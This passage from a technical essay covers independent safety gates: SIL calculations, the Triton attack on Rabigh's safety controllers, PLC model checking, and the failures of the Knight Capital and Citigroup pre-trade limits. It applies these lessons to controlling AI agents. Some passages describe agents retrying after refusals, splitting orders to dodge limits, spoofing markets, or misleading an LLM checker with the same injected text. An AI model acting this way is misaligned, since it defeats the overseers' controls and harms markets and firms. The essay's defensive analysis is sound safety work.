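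The general formula in IEC 61508 gives the same result. In the 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508-6* (2024), the independent part for two-out-of-three voting is 6λ² multiplied by the average downtime of a single channel and the average downtime of the system. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *PFD formulas in IEC 61508*, explain that these downtimes are T/2 and T/3 if one ignores repair time. Six times T/2 times T/3 is T², so the independent part is (λT)².

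That figure assumes that the three channels fail independently. In practice, one bad batch of sensors or one calibration mistake can disable all of them. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, warn that such shared causes can defeat redundancy. The usual model assigns a fraction β of all faults to shared causes, which adds βλT/2 to the total. With β = 5%:

(0.95 × λT)² + 0.05 × λT/2 ≈ 0.0003 + 0.0004 = 0.0007.

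The system reaches level 3, but about 60% of the remaining risk comes from shared causes. Adding channels would not help much, because in this model even a hundred of them would not reduce the 0.0004 from shared causes. Engineers reduce the risk more by making the channels different, for instance by using sensors from two manufacturers.

The calculated probability of failure will be too low if it leaves out parts of the system or faults that the tests miss. A shutdown needs the sensors, the logic and the valve all to work, so their probabilities of failure roughly add up. If a shutdown uses a group of three sensors (0.0007) and one valve (0.0088), the total is 0.0095, which puts the function back at level 2. The tests may also miss some faults, and the 61508 Association's *Fault Tolerant Systems* (2023) includes a separate term for these. Suppose the yearly test of a single channel finds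 90% of hidden faults, and the rest remain until a refit after ten years. The average probability of failure then rises from 0.0088 to about 0.017, which is only level 1.

The calculation assumes that faults occur randomly, at a steady rate and independently of when the plant needs the shutdown. An attacker can break both assumptions by disabling all three channels on the same evening and then causing the emergency. The probability of failure on demand is then close to 1, regardless of the values of λ, β and T.

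### What happened at Rabigh

In 2017 attackers nearly did this at the Petro Rabigh refinery and petrochemical complex in Saudi Arabia. Their malware, known as Triton, Trisis or HatMan, altered Schneider Electric's Triconex safety controllers. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) describes the attack as the first designed to allow physical damage and loss of life if the plant ran in an unsafe condition.

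The safety system was meant to work when all else failed, and it was supposed to be separate from the plant's other systems. CyberScoop's *Trisis investigator says Saudi plant outage could have been prevented* (2019) reports that Julian Gutmanis, who investigated the attack on site, said the plant had a secure architecture on paper. But the attackers crossed a badly configured boundary between the office network and the plant network. The safety system was connected to the plant's operations network, against recommended practice, according to the security firm Dragos in Automation World's *Cyber Attack Hits Safety System in Critical Infrastructure*. So there was a continuous path from the internet to the safety system.

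The one remaining physical barrier was a key switch on each Triconex controller. Engineers can load a new program only when the key is at PROGRAM. The switch was important because the protocol for loading programs did not require authentication, as the US government's industrial control security team, ICS-CERT, noted in *HatMan* (2017). A US advisory reissued as AusCERT's *ESB-2018.1187* (2018) states that the malware needed both access to the safety network and a key at PROGRAM.

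At Rabigh, the key was set to PROGRAM. Idaho National Laboratory's *Case Study* (2022) suggests that the attackers put it in that position, while Control Global's *First cyber attack on unguarded SIS reported* mentions an allegation that staff had left it there. The second account is more plausible because nobody can turn a metal key over a network, and Gutmanis's team came to suspect an outsider, not an employee. The controllers raised alarms, but according to Idaho National Laboratory, operators saw and dismissed them because their procedures required them to acknowledge such alarms only once a day.

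On 2 June the malware accidentally tripped one of the plant's safety controllers and stopped production for about a week. The investigation covered the mechanical and engineering side but not cybersecurity, Gutmanis told CyberScoop, and it blamed a malfunction. Dark Reading's *Triton/Trisis Attack Was More Widespread Than Publicly Known* (2019) attributes the mistaken diagnosis to Schneider Electric. The plant therefore missed an early warning, and the attackers stayed in its systems for two more months.

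On the evening of 4 August, six safety controllers tripped and the plant shut down again, although there was no emergency in the process. According to investigators at the security firm FireEye, quoted in ITPro's *TRITON malware threatens industrial machinery with physical damage*, a check comparing the program code on the controllers' redundant processors had failed. The controllers responded as they would to a hardware fault and took the plant to its safe state. The FBI attributes the anomaly to bugs in the malware. FireEye judged with moderate confidence that the attackers had shut the plant down by accident while developing a way to damage it.

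The safety system partly succeeded. A check against random faults caught a deliberate change, and because the system failed closed, the result was lost production rather than an explosion. But this depended on the attackers making a mistake. Without the bug, the plant might have kept running with a safety system the attackers controlled. Turning the key back would not have helped, because the malware worked in any key position once it was installed.

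A corrupted safety system does not cause an accident by itself. ICS-CERT points out that the safety system does not run the process, so a plant that is working correctly keeps running. The corrupted system becomes dangerous when somebody disturbs the process at the same time. At Rabigh the attackers had also reached an engineering workstation of the ordinary control system, so they had access to both of the layers that were supposed to fail separately. Gutmanis later said that responders "couldn't rely on the integrity of the safety systems", in remarks that WaterISAC, a security body for water utilities, passed on to its members.

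The FBI reports that the attackers later got back into a file server at the plant to find out how the plant had responded. In 2019 FireEye announced that it had found the same group at a second critical facility. The US Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* describes an indictment of Evgeny Gladkikh, an employee of a Russian defence ministry research institute. The indictment alleges that he and others designed Triton to make the safety systems fail while appearing to work normally, and that they later tried and failed to hack a US company that ran similar refineries. No court has tested these allegations.

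In June 2018, Schneider Electric released a controller version that fixed the vulnerability, but in 2022 the FBI warned that plants were still using older versions.

### Proving the shutdown program correct

A controller that nobody has tampered with may still run a faulty program. Voting among three processors doesn't protect against this, because all three run the same program and produce the same wrong output. Some engineers therefore use model checking, which searches a program's possible behaviour for violations of a requirement.

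A programmable controller repeats a short cycle in which it reads its inputs, runs its program and sets its outputs. The values of all its variables make up its state, and each cycle moves it to another state. The model checker looks for any sequence of inputs that leads to a forbidden state. If it finds one, it prints the sequence so that the engineers can see what went wrong.

A particle beam might be allowed to run only if the door to its room is shut and staff have searched the room since the door was last open. The program might set a variable called *searched* when staff press a button, and clear it only after the beam has run. If someone presses the button and shuts the door, a colleague can then open it, walk in and shut it behind him. The variable is still set, so the program allows the beam to run while he is inside. A model checker will find this sequence of events, which a tester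 may never try.

Real programs have far more states. Fifty yes-or-no variables allow about 10¹⁵ combinations, so the tools describe large sets of states with logical formulas instead of checking them one at a time. Some tools prove that a requirement holds for runs of any length. Others check only a fixed number of cycles, which is often enough to find a mistake but does not prove that longer runs meet the requirement.

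CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, built a model checking platform called PLCverif to go beyond testing for its own safety systems. *PLCverif* (Lopez-Miguel, Tournier and Fernandez, 2022) reports that CERN began using the platform internally in 2019 and released it as open source in 2020. *ESBMC-PLC+* (2026), which proposes a successor, reports that PLCverif found safety violations in one of CERN's beam interlocks that had passed manual review.

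The best-documented case is the access system of a new accelerator at GSI, a German research centre. This system keeps people out of areas with beam radiation, and it has too many possible configurations to test them all. Lopez-Miguel, Fernández Adiego and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Verification of PLCs as a Service*, describe how GSI's engineers wrote the requirements, one team at CERN wrote the program and another verified it. IEC 61511 recommends this kind of independence between the people who build critical software and those who validate it.

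GSI's engineers set out the requirements in precise forms such as tables and diagrams, so that the verifiers could check the program against them. The program used ready-made Siemens functions whose code the manufacturer hides, so the verifiers reconstructed each function from its manual and from simulations. Reconstructing one of them, which raises an error when equipment does not respond in time, took about 100 lines of code and six test tables of 25 cycles each. When the checker found a discrepancy, the teams corrected the program or the requirements and ran the checker again, until the program fully matched the formal requirements. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues believe this was the first time that one organisation had trusted another to verify a complete safety-critical program of this kind.

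Across CERN's projects, the most common discrepancy between a program and its requirements was an incomplete requirement, and the program already did what the engineers wanted. For example, one requirement might be that an output switches on when signal A is present, and another that it switches off when signal B is present. Neither specifies what should happen when both signals are present, so the order of two lines in the program determines the outcome. It is better to find such gaps before the system is used in a radiation area, but they also show that a proof only establishes that the program meets the listed requirements, which may be incomplete.

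The proof also depends on reconstructed functions that are known to match the Siemens originals only in the scenarios the team simulated, and on a verification tool that may have bugs. A proof about the program that engineers write would not have stopped Triton, because Triton also changed the controller's firmware.

### Independence for a gate around an AI controller

If an AI agent adjusted the feed to the 10-bar vessel, engineers could put a safety instrumented system behind it without knowing how the agent works, because the system doesn't rely on the operator's judgement. This is a big advantage over gates that assess whether the agent's reasons are good. But the agent must have no influence over the safety system, and at Rabigh that kind of separation existed mainly in theory.

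The gate needs its own pressure sensor, so that it never relies on the agent's readings. It also needs its own computer, and its own valve in case the agent bypasses the normal one. The agent may have good reasons to read the safety system's data, and the FBI recommends a one-way gateway for this purpose, which sends measurements out but blocks all incoming data.

Changing the gate's limits should require something the agent cannot do, such as turning a key in a locked cabinet. A digital signature is weaker protection if the signing key is on a machine the agent can use. ICS-CERT made the same objection to signed programs for the Triconex controllers, because the certificates were on the programming workstation. Somebody also has to check that the key is back in the right position. The FBI advises auditing the keys regularly and showing an alarm on the operators' screens whenever a controller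 is in PROGRAM mode.

Developers sometimes use a second language model to check the first, which makes the common-cause term important. Suppose the agent proposes a dangerous action in 1 task out of 100, and the checker misses 1 dangerous action out of 100. If the errors are independent, a dangerous action gets through once in 10,000 tasks. But if the text that misled the agent also misleads the checker half the time, one gets through once in 200 tasks. A pressure switch takes no text as input, so it does not share this weakness.

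The reliability figures are harder to apply to AI agents, because an agent that meets a refusal may try a different route to the same goal, which a rusty valve cannot do. A failure rate measured on ordinary requests is therefore a poor guide to what happens after an agent has made fifty attempts. For the same reason, a plant should treat an unexplained trip as possible evidence of misconduct by the agent, and investigate it before restoring the agent's access. At Rabigh, the engineers looked only for an equipment fault, and the attackers kept their access.

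A safety system doesn't need to know who caused a danger, because it can measure the danger directly. A pressure of 14 bar, for example, is too high whoever caused it. A bank can't measure fraud this way, since a payment to a thief can look exactly like a payment to a supplier. But it can measure the size and number of transactions and refuse those that exceed a limit.

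## Pre-trade limits at Knight Capital and Citigroup

US stockbrokers have had to apply limits of this kind since 2011. Investors generally trade on a stock exchange through a broker with direct access, so the broker's computers are the last place to stop a bad order before it reaches the exchange. Once the exchange has matched the order with a buyer or seller, the trade normally stands.

### What the rules require

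The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, adopted Rule 15c3-5 in November 2010. People in the industry call it the Market Access Rule. According to the SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), it covers brokers that trade directly on an exchange or a similar private venue, including those that let customers use their connection. Under the rule's text, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), a broker needs controls that reject an order before it reaches the market if

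- it would take the customer, or the broker itself, over a credit or capital threshold that the broker fixed in advance;
- its price or size is outside appropriate limits, either alone or together with other orders over a short period;
- it looks like a duplicate of an earlier order; or
- the customer may not trade that security, or the order does not yet meet some other legal condition.

The rule requires controls that are "reasonably designed" but sets no numerical thresholds, so each broker picks its own. This makes sense, because an order that is routine for a large bank could ruin a small firm. However, a broker can have every required control and still set the thresholds too high to stop anything.

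The broker must keep the controls under its "direct and exclusive control", so a hedge fund that trades through a broker's connection can't set its own limits. The one exception is that a broker may hand some of the legal checks, but not the financial limits, to a customer that is also a registered broker and knows the final client better. According to the National Law Review, SEC staff later added that this customer must not be trading for its own account. They also allowed brokers to use risk tools from independent suppliers.

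At least once a year the broker must review whether the controls work, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule.

The European rules for firms that trade by algorithm are more specific. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires limits on the price, value and volume of each order, and on the number of messages a firm sends to an exchange. It also requires a throttle that disables the system once a trading strategy has run a set number of times and keeps it off until a designated employee turns it back on. Alerts about disorderly trading must appear within five seconds. A yearly validation report takes the place of a chief executive's certificate. The firm's risk managers write the report, internal auditors check it and senior management approves it. The firm must also test its systems each year with twice the highest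 volume of the previous six months.

European firms must also have a kill switch ("kill functionality" in the regulation) that can immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders on every exchange. The text of the US rule does not require one. ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, explained in 2017 that the switch need not be a single button, provided that firms can cancel all their orders in an emergency. Exchanges need a kill switch too, as a backup that does not depend on the firm's own computers. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017), they must be able to cancel a member's orders when the member's own systems cannot, or when erroneous duplicates fill the order book.

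None of this had changed much by 2026. In June 2026 the SEC proposed to abolish Rule 611, which stops exchanges from executing orders at a worse price than another exchange is showing. The Market Access Rule mentions Rule 611 in an exemption for brokers that route orders between exchanges, so it would need what Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Landmark Rollback of Core Regulation* (2026) calls conforming amendments. These would probably not change the pre-trade limits. Sidley's *SEC Proposes Rescission of the Order Protection Rule* (2026) gives the deadline for comments as 17 August.

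In February, ESMA (2026) published a briefing for the EU's national regulators on pre-trade controls, testing and governance. The briefing is not binding, according to the law firm CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*. Trading counts as algorithmic if an algorithm determines any single parameter of an order, such as its price or timing, even when people intervene, according to JD Supra's *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading in the EU*. It does not count as algorithmic if the algorithm only chooses which exchange receives the order.

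The UK kept the European rules when it left the EU. Its Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) reviewed trading firms' controls in August 2025 and added no new rules, the law firm Charles Russell Speechlys reports. The FCA found large differences in how well firms complied, according to CMS's *FCA: Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls*.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. Its order router, SMARS, split a customer's order (the parent order) into smaller child orders for different exchanges. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how the router went wrong. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

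The router once had a function called Power Peg, which sent child orders until a counter showed that the parent order was full. Knight stopped using it in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 engineers moved the counter to another part of the program without retesting Power Peg. If someone had switched it on after that, it would have kept sending child orders even when the parent order was full.

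In July 2012 Knight prepared the router for a new programme for retail investors at the New York Stock Exchange. Engineers wrote code to replace Power Peg and reused Power Peg's old activation flag. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of the eight servers. Nobody checked the installation, and no written procedure required a check.

On the morning of 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag switched on Power Peg. It received 212 small parent orders and rapidly sent child orders for them, without regard to how many shares Knight had already bought or sold. In about 45 minutes, Knight made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, for more than 397 million shares. It ended up with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks and a short position of $3.15 billion in the other 74, meaning that it had sold shares it did not own and had to buy them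 back. Knight lost over $460 million.

Starting at about 8:01 that morning, well before the market opened at 9:30, an internal system sent Knight staff 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. After the opening, senior staff saw large positions build up on the firm's risk monitor. The monitor raised no automatic alerts, fell behind when trading was heavy, and did not show the limits, so staff had to remember them.

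Engineers then tried to find the fault while the router kept trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, and Power Peg began running on those as well. They could have disconnected the router without finding the fault, but Knight had no procedure for deciding when to do so.

Most of Knight's checks came before the router and examined the 212 parent orders, which were fine. The router had a price limit, but it did not apply to these orders because they arrived before the market opened and were meant for the opening auction. Like a gate in a grid's control room, the earlier checks could not stop the child orders, which the router created afterwards.

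The Market Access Rule was already in force, and Knight's compliance staff had concluded that the firm met it. They had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that these worked, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In March 2012 the chief executive signed the yearly certificate. Because of a drafting error that he did not notice, it stated only that Knight had "processes" to comply. This made the certificate defective, and a correctly worded one would have been false because Knight did not comply with the rule.

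Knight had a smaller accident in October 2011, when a trading desk used leftover test data to quote prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. Staff fixed that system but did not look for the same weakness elsewhere.

### The two missing checks

The first missing check compares what leaves the router with what entered it. For a parent order of Q shares, let F be the number of shares that child orders have already bought or sold, and O the number in child orders that are still open. The router may send another child order for q shares only if

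F + O + q ≤ Q.

The aim is never to trade more shares than the customer ordered, but a check that counted only completed trades would act too late. If a customer wants 1,000 shares, and Knight has bought 600 and has open orders for 300, it may order only 100 more. If it ordered more than that, all the open orders might fill and leave it with too many shares.

The count has to come from outside the code it checks. Another part of Knight's system detected that the 212 orders had been filled, but that information never reached the router.

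The second check limits the whole firm. Let n_s be the number of shares of stock s that the firm holds, with a minus sign for a short position, and let p_s be the price. Let V be the value of all open orders and v the value of the new one. The firm may send the new order only if

Σ |n_s| p_s + V + v ≤ L,

where the sum runs over all stocks and L is the firm-wide threshold. The bars around n_s make short positions count as positive amounts. Without them, Knight's long and short positions would have largely cancelled, and $6.65 billion of unwanted shares would have looked like $350 million. Knight had position limits for some trading groups, but these ignored open orders, and no firm-wide threshold could automatically stop new ones.

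Strictly applied, this formula would also block the sales that a firm over its threshold has to make to reduce its holdings. The formula therefore needs an exception for orders that reduce a position.

### How soon an automatic stop would have acted

Knight put shares that it could not match to a customer's order into an account called the 33 Account. The account had a $2 million limit on its gross position, which adds long and short positions together. But Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop orders.

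Knight's final gross position was $3.5 billion + $3.15 billion = $6.65 billion. Knight accumulated it in about 45 minutes, or 2,700 seconds, at an average of $2.46 million per second. At that rate, an automatic stop at $2 million would have acted after 2 / 2.46 = 0.8 seconds.

This assumes that the position grew at a steady rate from zero, that all of it went into the 33 Account, and that the stop took effect immediately. The SEC gives no minute-by-minute figures, and the real rate surely varied. But even at a hundredth of the average rate, the position would have reached the limit in less than a minute and a half.

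Because the account also held other kinds of position, a limit of $2 million might have caused many false alarms, and stopping a firm of this size is expensive. The same calculation works for higher limits. The last column is based on the assumption that Knight would have lost the same percentage, about 7%, of a position of any size.

| Gross position that triggers the stop | Time to reach it | Loss |
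|---|---|---|
| $2 million | 0.8 seconds | $0.14 million |
| $100 million | 41 seconds | $7 million |
| $1 billion | 6.8 minutes | $69 million |
| No automatic stop | 45 minutes | $460 million |

The estimated losses for the smaller positions are probably too high, because Knight's own orders were moving prices against it. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of all trading. The exact threshold mattered much less than having one that worked automatically. A person who needed five minutes to notice the problem and disconnect the router would have let through about $740 million.

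### Citigroup, 2 May 2022

Ten years later, several limits did catch a mistake by a trader at Citigroup's London brokerage. Two UK regulators fined the firm on 17 May 2024. The FCA imposed a fine of £27.8 million, and the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks and large investment firms, imposed one of £33.9 million. Their notices describe the controls in unusual detail.

The trader wanted to sell a $58 million basket of European shares to offset a client's trade. The order screen had one field for the basket's value and another for the number of units of a share index. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), the trader typed 58 million into the units field. A unit was worth about $7,684, so the basket came to $444 billion.

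The trader checked the total in only one field, which multiplied the number of units by the index price. The data feed for that price was down, so the software used −1 instead. The field therefore showed −58,000,000, which looked right to the trader, who expected to see 58 million. Other fields on the screen showed the correct total. If the software had left this field blank, or stopped when it had no price, the trader might have looked at one of the others.

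| Stage | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket as entered | 349 | $444 billion |
| Stopped in the order entry system | 58 | $248 billion |
| Rejected on arrival in the trading system | 7 | $7 billion |
| Passed to the trading algorithm | 284 | $189 billion |
| Suspended after trading had begun | 242 | $163 billion |
| Sold before the trader cancelled | | $1.4 billion |

The controls blocked $255 billion of orders before trading began. They blocked seven of those orders, worth $7 billion, because data was missing or markets were closed for a holiday, not because of the orders' size.

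The remaining $189 billion went to an algorithm that spreads a large order over the day in proportion to the usual volume of trading. Spreading the order limited the damage more than any of the checks did. If the trader had chosen to sell everything immediately, the firm would probably have sold far more than the $1.4 billion it did. It still sold 24 times what the trader had intended and lost $48 million. An index of European shares outside the UK fell by just over 4% within five minutes.

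### Why the hard blocks held and the soft blocks did not

The order entry system had hard blocks, which refused an order and could not be overridden by the trader, and soft blocks, which showed a warning that the trader could dismiss. Each order in the basket faced a hard block at $2 billion or 200 million shares, and soft blocks at $50 million and at 30% of the stock's average daily trading. The basket as a whole had a soft block at $100 million.

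The hard blocks stopped every order that exceeded them, whatever the trader believed about the basket, because they only compared two numbers.

The soft blocks also worked, in that they produced warnings. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) reports that a window opened with 711 messages, 65 of which were hard blocks. Only 18 lines were visible at a time. The system let the trader dismiss every soft warning with one click, without scrolling down, and the trader did so. The most useful warning, about the total value of the basket, was at the bottom of the list. Because of the missing price, it stated only that the system could not find the amount.

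Better design would have helped but might not have been enough. After dismissing the warnings, the trader clicked OK on a final confirmation that did show the total for the remaining orders, about $196 billion.

More fundamentally, a soft block returns the decision to the person who made the mistake. Select-before-operate has a similar weakness. The trader at Citigroup thought the basket was worth $58 million, and someone who believes that will dismiss a warning about its size as another false alarm. False alarms were common at the firm. After a smaller incident in November 2020, a trader explained that the warning window appeared frequently because of problems with market data and price limits. That year, the firm's compliance reviewers and auditors both found that nobody monitored how often traders overrode the warnings.

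The European rules describe a better procedure for orders that a firm's controls have blocked. If the firm still wants to send one, its risk managers must verify it and a designated person must authorise it, for that trade alone and only in exceptional circumstances. At Citigroup a colleague without the same false belief would only have had to read one number. (Second approvals have their own weaknesses, which banks have discovered with payments.)

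The hard blocks held, but they covered too little. A limit of $2 billion on each of 349 orders allows a basket of up to $698 billion. The average order in the mistaken basket was worth $1.27 billion and would have passed. What the desk needed was a limit on the sum,

v₁ + v₂ + … + v₃₄₉ ≤ L,

where v_i is the value of order i. Citigroup's New York desk had had such a limit since 2013, set at $4 billion by the time of the incident. The London desk had none. Within two weeks the firm added it there and cut the limit for each order from $2 billion to $250 million.

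Citigroup's London business also had a hard block on orders larger than 95% of a stock's average daily trading, but it covered orders sent straight to an exchange and not those that passed through the trading algorithms. The FCA found that this limit would have cancelled the entire basket had it applied. As with the Polish wind farms' maintenance connections, the problem came through a path that the check did not cover.

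Some of the later controls had also weakened. One suspended trading in a stock if its price moved too far after the order arrived. Staff had raised the threshold from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, and nobody reviewed it for two years. On 2 May the control suspended only eight orders.

Staff also monitored the trades, but the usual team was on leave, and the team covering for it did not act on 284 alerts about oversized orders. Its members phoned other desks and read the news to find out why the market was falling. A separate risk team's software filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. That team emailed about the problem 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order.

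The trader noticed the problem at 09:07, on seeing a position that made no sense, and took several attempts to cancel, succeeding at 09:10:30. At the average rate of selling that morning, about $350 million of the $1.4 billion would have been sold in those three and a half minutes. That delay is a good reason to test a kill switch before it is needed.

### Checks that disappear

A year before the mistaken basket, Citigroup had an accident much like Knight's. In May 2021 its router began sending about 600 child orders per second for a single stock. The exchange noticed before Citigroup did. By the time staff cancelled the parent order, the router had generated 1,066,493 child orders.

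The router was supposed to check for duplicate orders. A few months earlier, the business had asked its engineers to switch off some checks on parent orders because another system already performed them. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority, a software bug caused this change to also switch off the duplicate check on child orders and checks on volume and price. The people monitoring the router saw nothing unusual because the alerts came from the disabled checks.

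If a gate rejects nothing, it may therefore be because all orders are good or because the gate is off. Plants test shutdown valves at intervals for the same reason. A trading firm can regularly send an order that the gate should reject, in a test environment with the same settings as the live system, especially after every software change. The tests also need to follow an order through all the systems it will pass through. An outside reviewer criticised Citigroup for testing each system separately, because this would not reveal gaps between systems.

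Traders at Citigroup could also change some of their own limits. Between January 2020 and February 2021, equity derivatives traders changed the maximum value in their quoting system about 985 times, including 31 increases, without the approval that the firm's policy required. The traders did not know they needed approval, and the software accepted the changes without it.

### Proving that order handling is correct

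The first of Knight's missing checks is simple enough to prove correct by hand. Let F be the number of shares that child orders have filled, O the number they could still fill, and S = F + O. S starts at zero, and the check releases a new order only if S would stay at or below Q. When an order fills, shares move from O to F, so S stays the same. When the exchange cancels an order, S falls. Nothing else changes S, so neither S nor F can exceed Q.

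The proof shows which details the programmers have to get right. For example, an order that the router has asked to cancel must count as open until the exchange confirms the cancellation, because it may still fill. The firm-wide check has a weaker guarantee. Rising prices can push the firm over its threshold without a new order, so the check can only ensure that no order takes the firm over the threshold at the prices known when that order is released.

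Researchers have used software to verify the more complicated logic of exchanges. In *The Design and Regulation of Exchanges*, Mohit Garg and Suneel Sarswat (2022) studied the method that most stock exchanges use, which matches each new order with those already waiting. They specified three properties: no buyer and seller with compatible prices remain unmatched, orders with better prices go first, then earlier orders, and matching neither creates nor loses shares. Using software that checks every step of a proof, they showed that these properties fully determine the correct output and that a natural matching algorithm satisfies them. They then extracted a verified program that can detect any violation in an exchange's trading records.

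A regulator can use that program to check an exchange without access to the exchange's code. It would not have helped Knight, because all 4 million of Knight's trades were valid under the exchange's rules and even a perfectly verified exchange would have executed them. A proof about Knight's new code would not have helped either, because the eighth server was still running the old code.

### Limits on an AI trader

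Most of these limits would work unchanged if an AI agent chose the orders. A maximum order value, a price range, a cap on messages, a duplicate check, a list of permitted securities and a threshold on total exposure all depend on the order and the firm's position. The same checks would apply whether a trader misread a screen or a prompt injection misled an agent.

Soft blocks might not stop an AI agent. It could read all 711 warnings in moments, which the trader could not, but it might be wrong about the order in the same way, or dismiss them as one more step in its task. The firm should make every limit a hard block for the agent and let only someone else override it. For the same reason, the agent's account should not have permission to change limits, switch off checks or restart a system that a throttle has disabled.

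The firm also has to add up exposure across agents. Fifty agents with a limit of $10 million each can together buy $500 million of the same stock, just as 349 acceptable orders could make up an unacceptable basket. An agent might also respond to a refusal by splitting one large order into many small ones. Limits that apply over a period of time catch this, and both the US and the European rules provide for them.

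A kill switch for an AI trader has to do more than the European rule requires. The rule covers unexecuted orders, and cancelling them does not stop an agent from sending new ones a second later. The firm should therefore block the agent's access before cancelling its orders. It also needs someone who can manage the remaining position, which may be half of a trade that made sense only when complete.

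A series of trades can cause harm even if each one stays within the pre-trade limits. An agent could repeatedly buy 1,000 shares at $101 and sell them at $100. Its position would never exceed $101,000, but after a thousand rounds it would have lost $1 million. A limit on total losses would stop this. Knight had a loss limit that automatically shut down some strategies of one trading group, but the limit did not cover its router.

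Market manipulation is harder to stop. In spoofing, a common form, a trader places orders they intend to cancel. Suppose an agent wants to sell 2,000 shares at a good price. It places fifty orders to buy 1,000 shares each, slightly below the market price. Other traders see strong demand and raise their bids. The agent sells its shares to them and cancels the fifty orders. Each order had a normal size and price, no two had to be identical, and the firm's exposure stayed small.

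No monitor can block all spoofing and nothing else, because the offence depends on the trader's intent. An honest trader who changed her mind could leave the same record of orders and cancellations. As with information flow, the firm can only enforce a stricter rule, such as a minimum time that orders must stay open. Such a rule would also hinder honest traders, who cancel quickly when prices move so that they don't trade at an outdated price.

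The European rules therefore leave manipulation to surveillance after the event. Software has to search all of a firm's orders for suspicious patterns, and staff investigate what it finds. The alerts are due by the start of the next trading day, or by its end if people do part of the work. By then, an agent that had found a profitable way to mislead other traders could have used it for a whole day without exceeding any limit.

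## Two-person approval of payments: Bangladesh Bank and Bybit

Banks rely mainly on a second person to catch fraudulent payments that stay within the limits. Under the maker-checker rule, one employee (the maker) creates a payment, which waits in a queue until a different employee (the checker) releases it. The rule is the usual form of separation of duty in finance, and it is older than computers, since firms have long required two signatures on a cheque.

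The rule protects against honest mistakes, because the checker may notice an extra zero, and against theft by the maker, who now needs an accomplice. Both protections fail if the checker approves everything in the queue without checking it.

A good checker compares the payee, account number and amount with an invoice or contract. Some systems require the checker to retype the amount and hold the payment if the two entries differ. This works well if the checker types from the invoice, but copying the figure from the maker's screen repeats any mistake the maker made.

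### The Clark-Wilson model

In a 1987 paper, David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney turned this kind of practice into a model for computer systems. Military security was mostly concerned with who could read secrets, whereas businesses worry more about who can change their records. NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* records a three-day meeting held in response to the paper in October 1987.

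Clark and Wilson call the records that matter, such as account balances, constrained data, and anything that arrives from outside, such as a payment request, unconstrained data. Users can change constrained data only by running a certified procedure on it, and the system keeps a list of permitted triples of user, procedure and data. This is stricter than an access matrix, in which a clerk with the right to write to an account could set the balance to any number. With the triple (clerk, transfer, accounts), she can do only what the transfer procedure does.

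Suppose account A holds $5,000 and account B holds $1,000. Nadia creates a payment of $300 from A to B, and Omar releases it. The model has nine rules. People apply the five certification rules (C) when they set up or review the system, and the computer applies the four enforcement rules (E) every time someone uses it.

| Rule | Requirement | In this transfer |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | A verification procedure confirms that the data are valid | The balances add up to the ledger's total, $6,000 |
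| C2 | Each procedure turns valid data into valid data | *Release* takes $300 from A and adds $300 to B, or does neither |
| C3 | The triples separate duties | Nadia has *create* and Omar has *release* |
| C4 | Each procedure logs enough to reconstruct what it did | The log holds both names, the accounts and the amount |
| C5 | A procedure that takes outside input either makes it valid or rejects it | *Create* rejects a negative amount |
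| E1 | Only certified procedures can change constrained data | Nobody can type a new balance into the database |
| E2 | A user can run a procedure only if the list has the triple | The system refuses if Nadia tries *release* |
| E3 | The system authenticates every user | Omar logs in first |
| E4 | Only the certifier of a procedure can change its list of users, and the certifier cannot run it | The administrator who gave Omar *release* cannot release payments |

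Afterwards A holds $4,700 and B holds $1,300, so the total is still $6,000. By induction, the balances remain valid after any number of transfers if they are valid at the start, only certified procedures can change them, and each of those procedures leaves them valid.

However, the balances would also add up to $6,000 if account B belonged to a thief. The induction shows that the books are consistent, but only Omar judges whether the payment is for a real debt.

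In a small bank, Nadia and Omar may cover for each other, so each of them needs both procedures. The triples then allow Nadia to release a payment she created. To prevent this, *release* has to compare the two names on each payment and refuse if they match. This check compares user accounts rather than people, so a thief who can log in as both Nadia and Omar can still pass it.

### Splitting a key among several people

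Cryptography can enforce a version of two-person approval without relying on a bank's list of users. Anyone who can sign with a cryptocurrency wallet's private key can spend the money in it, so owners of large wallets split the power to sign among several people.

One way to require more than one approval is a multi-signature wallet, a program on a blockchain that stores the public keys of n owners and a threshold t. It executes a transaction only if at least t different owners have validly signed it. With t = 2 and n = 3, the owners can lose one key and still spend, while a thief who steals one key cannot spend the funds. Raising t makes theft harder but also makes lost keys more likely to lock the owners out.

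The other way is a threshold signature, which divides a single key so that nobody ever holds all of it. For two signers out of three, take a straight line f(x) = s + ax, where s is the private key and a is a random number. The signers receive f(1), f(2) and f(3). Any two points determine the line and therefore s, while a single point fits every possible s. With s = 20 and a = 5, the shares are 25, 30 and 35, and the first two signers could recover the key as 2 × 25 − 30 = 20. (Real systems do this arithmetic modulo a very large prime.)

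If they did recover it, whichever computer put the shares together could then spend alone. Some signature schemes avoid this. A Schnorr signature contains the number z = k + cs, where k is a fresh random number and c is a hash that depends on the transaction m. The first two signers can each compute a part:

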